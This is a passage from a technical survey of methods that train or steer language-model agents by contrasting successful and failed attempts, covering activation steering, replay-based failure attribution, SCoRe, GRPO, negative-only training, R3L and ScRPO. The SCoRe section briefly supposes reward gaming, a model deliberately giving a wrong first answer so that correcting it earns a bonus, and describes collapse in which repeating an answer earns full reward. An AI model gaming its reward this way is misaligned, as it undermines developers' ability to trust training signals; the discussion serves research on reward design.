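|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an egg | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
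| Clean a plate | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, −2) |
| Find a lamp | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The runs in each pair differ in both how systematically the agent searches and which room it is in. The room difference changes direction from pair to pair, so it cancels in the average, while the search difference remains. Adding half of the average to an agent's state of (1, 3) gives (2, 3), which makes the search more systematic without changing the room. Averaging removes only irrelevant differences that vary in this way. If the successful runs always ended in the same room, the average would still include a room difference.

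Zhao and colleagues use a related calculation instead of the average. They subtract what the two sides of a pair have in common and take the first principal component, which is the direction in which the remaining numbers vary most. Opposite signs don't cancel, because variation depends on the size of a difference and not on its sign. In the example, the squared differences add up to 14 each for searching and for the room, and the principal component points along (1, 1), halfway between the two. The calculation therefore works best when the relevant difference is also the largest.

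There is some evidence that the network's internal state differs between successful and failed runs. Successes and failures form separate clusters when these states are plotted, and a simple classifier distinguished them with 88% to 99.6% accuracy. However, for whole runs the method records the state at the last token, when the agent may already have seen whether it succeeded, so the clusters could partly reflect how the run ended.

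The method also builds pairs from a single failed run by contrasting its useful steps with its invalid or repeated ones. For a new task, it retrieves the eight most similar past tasks, computes a direction from their pairs, and adds it to the activations at every token, leaving the weights unchanged. The table shows average scores on four sets of household, shopping, science and navigation tasks.

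| Memory | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Written general advice | 28.5 | 29.9 | 31.8 |
| Written routines | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| One average direction for all tasks (CAA) | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| One average direction for all tasks (Mass-Mean) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Direction from similar tasks | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Direction and written routines | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

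The new method beat general advice but not written routines, and combining it with the routines gave the best average for every model. Its advantage over the fixed directions may come from choosing similar tasks, using the principal component, or both. None of these comparisons includes a random or reversed direction of the same strength, so they don't show whether the contrast between success and failure matters.

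This use of pairs is closer to the original contrastive learning than a written lesson is, because it represents positives and negatives as points in a space and calculates with them. However, the network isn't trained with a loss to separate them. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models usually don't provide.

### Whether the point of divergence is the cause

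Suppose in the email task the successful agent first opens the calendar, while the failed one goes straight to the mailbox. The runs diverge at this step, but the failure comes from the later decision to ask before deleting anything. The cause can also come before the runs diverge, as when both agents make the same mistake but only one notices and repairs it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading finished runs cannot separate a cause from something that occurs alongside it. They cite a study in which agents often failed to check results even in successful runs. Comparing failed runs with successful ones can rule out such features as sufficient causes, but it can't determine which of the remaining differences matters. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has a model identify the one critical step in a failed run, preferring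 the earliest among similar candidates. The prompt gives the model only the record of the run, from which it must judge whether the run would have succeeded without that error.

To test a suspected step, researchers can restore the agent and its environment to that point, change the action, and let the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) defines the effect as the difference between two success rates:

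effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Suppose the agent succeeds in eight of ten continuations when it deletes the clearly unwanted emails first, and in two of ten when it repeats its original decision. Repeating the original decision shows how often a second try would succeed anyway, so the effect of deleting those emails first is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent succeeds in three of ten continuations whether or not it opens the calendar, opening it has no measurable effect.

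The methods differ in what they run again.

| Method | What the agent repeats | What this can test |
|---|---|---|
| ContraMem | Nothing while building the memory | Only whether the finished memory helps on new tasks |
| CORE | The whole problem, with the new lesson | Whether the lesson can lead to a success |
| *Beyond Outcome Feedback* | Whole tasks, with and without stored lessons | Whether the lessons improve the runs |
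| *Agent-Reflex* | The rest of the run from the first error, with a corrective rule | Whether a run can recover from that point |
| *Beyond Skill Evolution* | One decision, with different information in the prompt | Whether the information changes that decision |
| *Causal Agent Replay* | The run from one step onwards, with that step chosen afresh | Whether the outcomes shift |
| *ReplayRCA* | The rest of the run, with the new and the original action | Whether that action changes the chance of success |

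Among methods that contrast successes with failures, *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a causal test. It pairs runs from nine models, restores the environment at the first error in a failed run, and keeps a correction only if the agent then passes the verifier. But it doesn't also run the agent from that point without the correction, so it can't show how often the agent would have recovered by itself. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) first compares successful and failed runs, and repeats a decision only if the comparison leaves the cause unclear. It examines the immediate decision, not the final outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures outcomes, but its validation used artificial problems with known causes.

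A lesson can be useful even if it names the wrong cause of a failure. Advice to check every email before acting, for example, might prevent the deletion mistake without identifying it. The gains from ContraMem and the other memory methods are therefore stronger evidence that their lessons are useful than that their explanations of particular failures are correct.

Restoring an earlier state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of a state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise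 separates deciding which restored states are fit for causal analysis from finding the cause. Starting both continuations from the same copy keeps the comparison between two actions fair, but researchers can only show that the result applies to the original failure by checking the copy against the original run.

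## Training models on mistakes and their corrections

A written lesson helps a model only while it is in the prompt. If training could build the habit of correcting mistakes into the model's weights, the model would not need written lessons. But training on corrections can also improve the model's first answers, leaving fewer mistakes to correct, so a higher score does not show that the model has become better at correcting them.

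### Errors and corrections in pretraining

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on word problems that a program generates and solves. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each room of a school. The arithmetic is easy, so models usually fail by starting on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on.

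The program can insert such errors with a fixed probability at the start of each step. It names a quantity that the solver can't compute yet, adds a special token that means "go back", and then continues with a correct step, without explaining the mistake. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so those trained on errors had fewer problems to train on. The middle column of the table covers problems that need 23 operations, although the models had trained only on problems that need at most 15.

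| Probability of an error at each step | Accuracy, 23 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 97.5% |

A model can train on many errors without learning to make them if each wrong step is less likely than each correct one. Suppose that two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong, and that the program inserts an error half the time. Each correct step then has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06, so a model that writes the most likely step still writes a correct one. With an error probability of 0.2, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

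As in ordinary pretraining, the loss doesn't contrast correct steps with wrong ones, so the model learns to predict the wrong steps too. Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the wrong steps out of the loss, which raised the average only from 97.5% to 97.7%.

Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. With a small adjustment, a model trained only on error-free solutions could judge with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Ye and colleagues used these judgments to make the model rewrite suspicious steps, but accuracy on a set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on errors and corrections raised accuracy to 95%.

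### Adding corrections later

Developers usually start from a pretrained model, so Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on errors and corrections. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. With an error probability of 0.2, average accuracy ended between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning. Training all the weights on as much new text as the original pretraining used raised accuracy to 96.9%. Pretraining on errors and corrections from the start, with twice the original amount of text, worked about as well.

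Real solutions rarely include marked and corrected mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tested an easier substitute, in which a program takes a later step from the same solution and inserts it early as the mistake. Average accuracy was 95.5% when the probability of inserting a mistake was 0.1, but fell to 74.6% when it was 0.5. One likely reason is that some later steps are already possible at the point where they are inserted, so the "go back" token marks correct steps as errors. These steps are false negatives, like the second picture of a dog in image training.

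Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy (2024), in *Internalized Self-Correction for Large Language Models*, propose something similar for ordinary text. They replace about 15% of sentences with wrong ones, each followed by a note on the mistake and the right sentence, and compare this to negative sampling for word embeddings. The resemblance is loose, because negative sampling lowers the score of the wrong word, while their method also trains the model to write the wrong sentence. Their only evidence is one example, in which the fine-tuned model is given the false statement that an hour has 50 minutes, corrects it, and converts three hours into 10,800 seconds. A comparison model doesn't correct the statement and gets 9,000, but it is a weak baseline because the sample of its training data also contains a wrong line that isn't marked as wrong.

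### Better first answers without better repairs

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their chain of thought and then check it or try another approach. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every point where eight such models reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Everything after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

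Kang and colleagues then tested whether better training examples would produce more repairs. They collected about 6,000 mathematics problems, each with two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one that corrects a wrong answer along the way and one that is right from its first answer on. They made five training sets from the same problems, varying the shares of the two kinds of solution. In the table, the repair chance is the probability that a model's next answer is right when its current one is wrong.

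| Training solutions with a repair | Llama-3.1-8B: repair chance | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: repair chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Reading thousands of successful repairs had no visible effect on either model's ability to make them.

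Longer checking in the training solutions did help, but unexpectedly it mostly improved the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, and kept the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that continued checking shows the model several ways to solve the same problem. They found the same pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reasoning grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

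These findings seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues, but the two studies count different things as a correction. Suppose a model working on 325 − 74 starts to compute 7 − 2 in the tens column, goes back, borrows and reaches 251. Ye and colleagues would call this a corrected error. Kang and colleagues would record a correct first answer, because the model corrected the step before giving any answer. Training could therefore make a model better at correcting its wrong steps, and Kang and colleagues would record the improvement as better first answers.

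The training also differed. Ye and colleagues taught self-correction during pretraining, using one kind of error that was marked in the text immediately after it occurred. Their attempts to add the ability after pretraining with little compute mostly failed. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on a few thousand problems, where a correction might come long after the mistake.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in the pretraining experiments came from corrections. The models went back an average of 0.3 times per problem, so they could have corrected mistakes in up to 30% of problems, enough to explain the whole improvement. But they may instead have learned to choose better steps in the first place. Blocking the "go back" token during the test would show which explanation is right.

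### SCoRe and the reward for improving

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, an older method that trains models to revise complete answers. They tested it on Google's Gemini models of the time. The model answers a question, receives a general instruction to correct any error, and answers again. A verifier scores both answers during training, but at test time the model gets no feedback on whether its first answer was right.

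Kumar and colleagues first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate revisions it had produced itself. The table shows results on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The last two columns are shares of all problems, so they differ from the repair and harm rates in the accounting formula.

| Training | First answer right | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
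| Imitate successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitate wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with pairs of right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful revisions did not learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding pairs of correct answers to the training data caused the opposite problem, and the model neither fixed wrong answers nor spoiled right ones. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. It resembles the collapse of an image network that gives every picture the same embedding, because in both cases a trivial solution satisfies the training objective.

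Distribution shift, a mismatch between the training examples and the situations a model is later used in, also limited imitation. As training continued, the model became better at repairing a fixed set of old answers but worse at repairing its own new ones. The corrections applied to mistakes it no longer made in the same way. This mismatch may also have affected the experiment by Kang and colleagues, which trained models on repairs of another model's mistakes.

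Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers avoids distribution shift, but it did not prevent collapse when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second answer. Both answers improved together, and the difference between them did not grow. A model that gives the best possible first answer and then repeats it earns as much reward on the training problems as one that makes a real correction.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first one, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

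reward for the second answer = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, preferably above 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −2. If training credited this bonus to the first answer too, the model could increase its reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. There is no sign of this on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were correct both with and without the bonus.

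After revision, SCoRe's accuracy on mathematics was 23.0 points higher than the untrained model's. Better first answers account for 7.4 points, fewer correct answers spoiled during revision for 14.4, and more wrong answers repaired for only 1.2, or six problems out of 500. The model therefore mainly learned to stop damaging its answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the share of problems repaired rose by contrast from 7.9% to 15.2%, while first-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

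Both stages contributed to the gains from revision. On MATH, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced better first answers (61.8%), but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so the results do not show whether further rounds would help.

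### GRPO as a contrast within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a model on several attempts at the same problem. A verifier gives each attempt a reward r, and GRPO converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5.

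The problem is thus the anchor, the successful attempts are positives and the failed ones are negatives. *MulFeRL* (2026) shows that, at the start of an update, GRPO raises the average log-probability of the successes relative to that of the failures. If we ignore small technical terms, the direction is

√(p(1 − p)) × (average gradient of successes − average gradient of failures)

where p is the share of successes and each gradient is the change in the weights that would make an attempt more likely. The weight is largest when half the attempts succeed. If all of them succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) describes for tasks that are too easy or too hard. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no success in 66% of cases. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance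 GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with eight failures and concerns how to divide attempts among problems so that fewer go to waste.

The difference between two averages equals the average difference over all pairs. In the example, two successes and six failures form 12 pairs, and GRPO learns from all of them together. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for each pair, GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards pushes the model in the same direction as DPO, which trains on preference pairs, and that the two methods differ only in how much weight they give the pair. The proof leaves out clipping, which limits the size of GRPO's updates.

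DPO gives a pair less weight once the model separates the two answers well, while GRPO's weight depends only on how many attempts in the group succeeded. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) lists GRPO's insensitivity to how well the model separates answers as a limitation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had already rewritten GRPO as a contrastive loss with adaptive weights and proved that, under mild assumptions, repeated updates raise the success rate above the starting model's.

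If models learn mainly from the contrast between successes and failures, small groups of attempts should be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* discusses the paper *It Takes Two*, in which groups of two performed as well as groups of 16. According to the guide, however, pairs work best when the model solves 30% to 70% of problems. At a success rate of 10%, only 18% of pairs contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 16.

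### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight attempts at each, using only the correct attempts, only the wrong ones, or both. The table shows how often one attempt succeeds, and how often at least one of 256 does. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

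| Attempts used in training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

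Training the model only on what to avoid raised its score on MATH with one attempt by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO, which trains on both correct and incorrect attempts. Training on correct attempts alone raised the score by 10.9 points but made the model's answers less varied, so it solved fewer problems when it had 256 attempts. Using both kinds of attempts therefore added very little here. With 256 attempts on AIME, every other row of the table is within two problems of GRPO.

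A failed attempt doesn't contain the right answer, so the improvement has to come from what the model has already learned. Suppose the next word in a subtraction is "swap" with probability 0.5, "borrow" with 0.3 and "regroup" with 0.2, and only "swap" leads to a wrong answer. After a failure with "swap", the loss used by Zhu and colleagues changes the three words' scores in proportion to −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. The scores of both good options rise, and the score of "borrow", which was already the more likely of the two, rises more. After a success with "borrow", the changes are proportional to −0.15 for "swap", +0.21 for "borrow" and −0.06 for "regroup", so the score of "regroup" falls even though it is also a good option.

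This explanation implies that failures are useful only if the model's other options are good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this, finding that training on failures worked about as well as training on successes where the model was already strong, but that training on successes was consistently better for logic puzzles the model was poorly prepared for. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training only on failures in all three stages matched standard reinforcement learning on problems like those in training.

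Models can improve even by imitating wrong solutions. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a model to imitate 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved substantially, though by 5% to 10% less than one that imitated correct solutions to the same problems. Long wrong solutions contain many sound steps, so training a model to avoid a whole solution also discourages good reasoning.

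Which mistakes a model is trained on may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, citing an earlier finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

These experiments measured improvement in a model's first attempt, or in its chance of success over many independent attempts. None of them had a model revise an answer.

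### R3L: going back to the point of error

R3L creates the missing successes by repairing failures. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, use groups of eight attempts, as in many GRPO experiments, but only four of them start from scratch:

1. The model makes four attempts at a task.
2. It reads each attempt with the feedback from the environment, diagnoses any problem, and names the turn where the trouble began.
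3. If the attempt was not a clean success, the model restarts from that turn with the diagnosis in its prompt.
4. Training joins the original beginning to the new ending and leaves out the diagnosis, so that the model learns to act well without it.
5. The loss ignores the turns that the two versions share.

The result is close to Winston's near miss because the two attempts are identical up to a chosen point, though they can differ in many ways after it. Ignoring the shared beginning also keeps training from discouraging good early steps because of a later mistake.

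Most attempts at hard tasks fail. Shi and colleagues argue that the many small pushes away from these failures scatter the model's probability over many other outputs, so they give the best attempts in each group a fixed weight of 3. In a group with two successes out of eight, this raises the total push towards successes from 3.46 to 6, while the push away from failures stays at 3.46. Zhu and colleagues instead gave successes less weight, but their model already solved 63% of MATH problems before training.

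Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on 92.8% of simulated household tasks when trained with R3L, compared with 72.0% with GRPO, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 72.1%, compared with 47.4%. Critique-GRPO, a competing method that also learns from written criticism, scored higher on GSM8K, at 79.8%. R3L's lead on the household tasks is partly due to GRPO's training becoming unstable there. With Qwen2.5-7B, R3L led GRPO by only 1.5 points on the same tasks (94.8% against 93.3%) and by 8.6 points on a set of 500 MATH problems.

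The ablations used the smaller model. The table averages its scores over three agent tasks and six sets of mathematics problems.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| R3L | 43.1 |
| Shared beginnings included in the loss | 42.3 |
| No extra weight for successes | 40.8 |
| No reflection or retries | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 34.8 |

Reflection and retries together added 4.2 points, while restricting the loss to the part where the attempts diverge added 0.8. About half of the lead over GRPO remains without any retries, so that half must come from the extra weight for successes and other changes to the training. The ablation removed reflection and retries together, so it doesn't show whether the reflection itself mattered. Retrying from the same turn without a diagnosis would have shown this.

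All of these scores come from attempts without a diagnosis or a retry, so the improvement they measure is in first attempts. The small model's retries on household tasks also improved during training. At first they earned hardly more reward than the original attempts, but later they earned up to 60% more. Over all of training, 64.7% of its retries on these tasks beat the original attempt, compared with 16.4% on mathematics. The retries relied on feedback from the environment, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether the finished model can correct itself without that feedback.

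### ScRPO: rewarding the analysis of a mistake

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the contrast to reflections instead of solutions. The method first trains a model with GRPO, using only problems the model solves between about a third and two thirds of the time, and stores its wrong solutions in an error pool. After every five rounds, the method shows the model some of these solutions, tells it that they are wrong, and asks it to analyze each one and then correct it.

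The model writes 12 responses to each mistake. If three of them end in the right answer, those three each get an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the other nine each get −0.25. Training then changes the probability of the analysis but not of the corrected solution. An analysis therefore counts as a positive example if a right answer follows it, even if it explains the error incorrectly.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

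| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 74.6% |
| None, but prompted to check its answer | 59.2% | 74.6% |
| GRPO | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 63.6% | 76.7% |
| ScRPO, all problems used | 63.7% | 76.6% |
| ScRPO, whole response rewarded | 63.4% | 76.1% |
| ScRPO | 64.8% | 77.8% |

ScRPO had the highest average for both models, but it led DAPO by only 1.2 and 1.1 points. Removing either of its two special features, the selection of problems or the restriction to the analysis, left it no better than DAPO, except in one case where it led by 0.1 points.

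These tests again score single answers, so the smaller model's 6.0-point gain is an improvement in first answers. The share of mistakes in the error pool that the models corrected also rose, from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for the 1.5B model and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the 7B model. Li and colleagues treat this as a direct measure of self-correction, but a model that has become better at mathematics would also correct more of its old mistakes, and they did not test the GRPO models on the same pool.

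The repair rates are also surprisingly low. The pool contains only problems that the model had recently solved in at least a third of its attempts, so it should succeed about that often when starting again from the question. When the prompt included a wrong solution and an instruction to analyse it, the 1.5B model began at a quarter of that rate and never got close to it. The wrong solution seems to have made the problem harder, as it did for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, where starting again repaired more answers than revising them.
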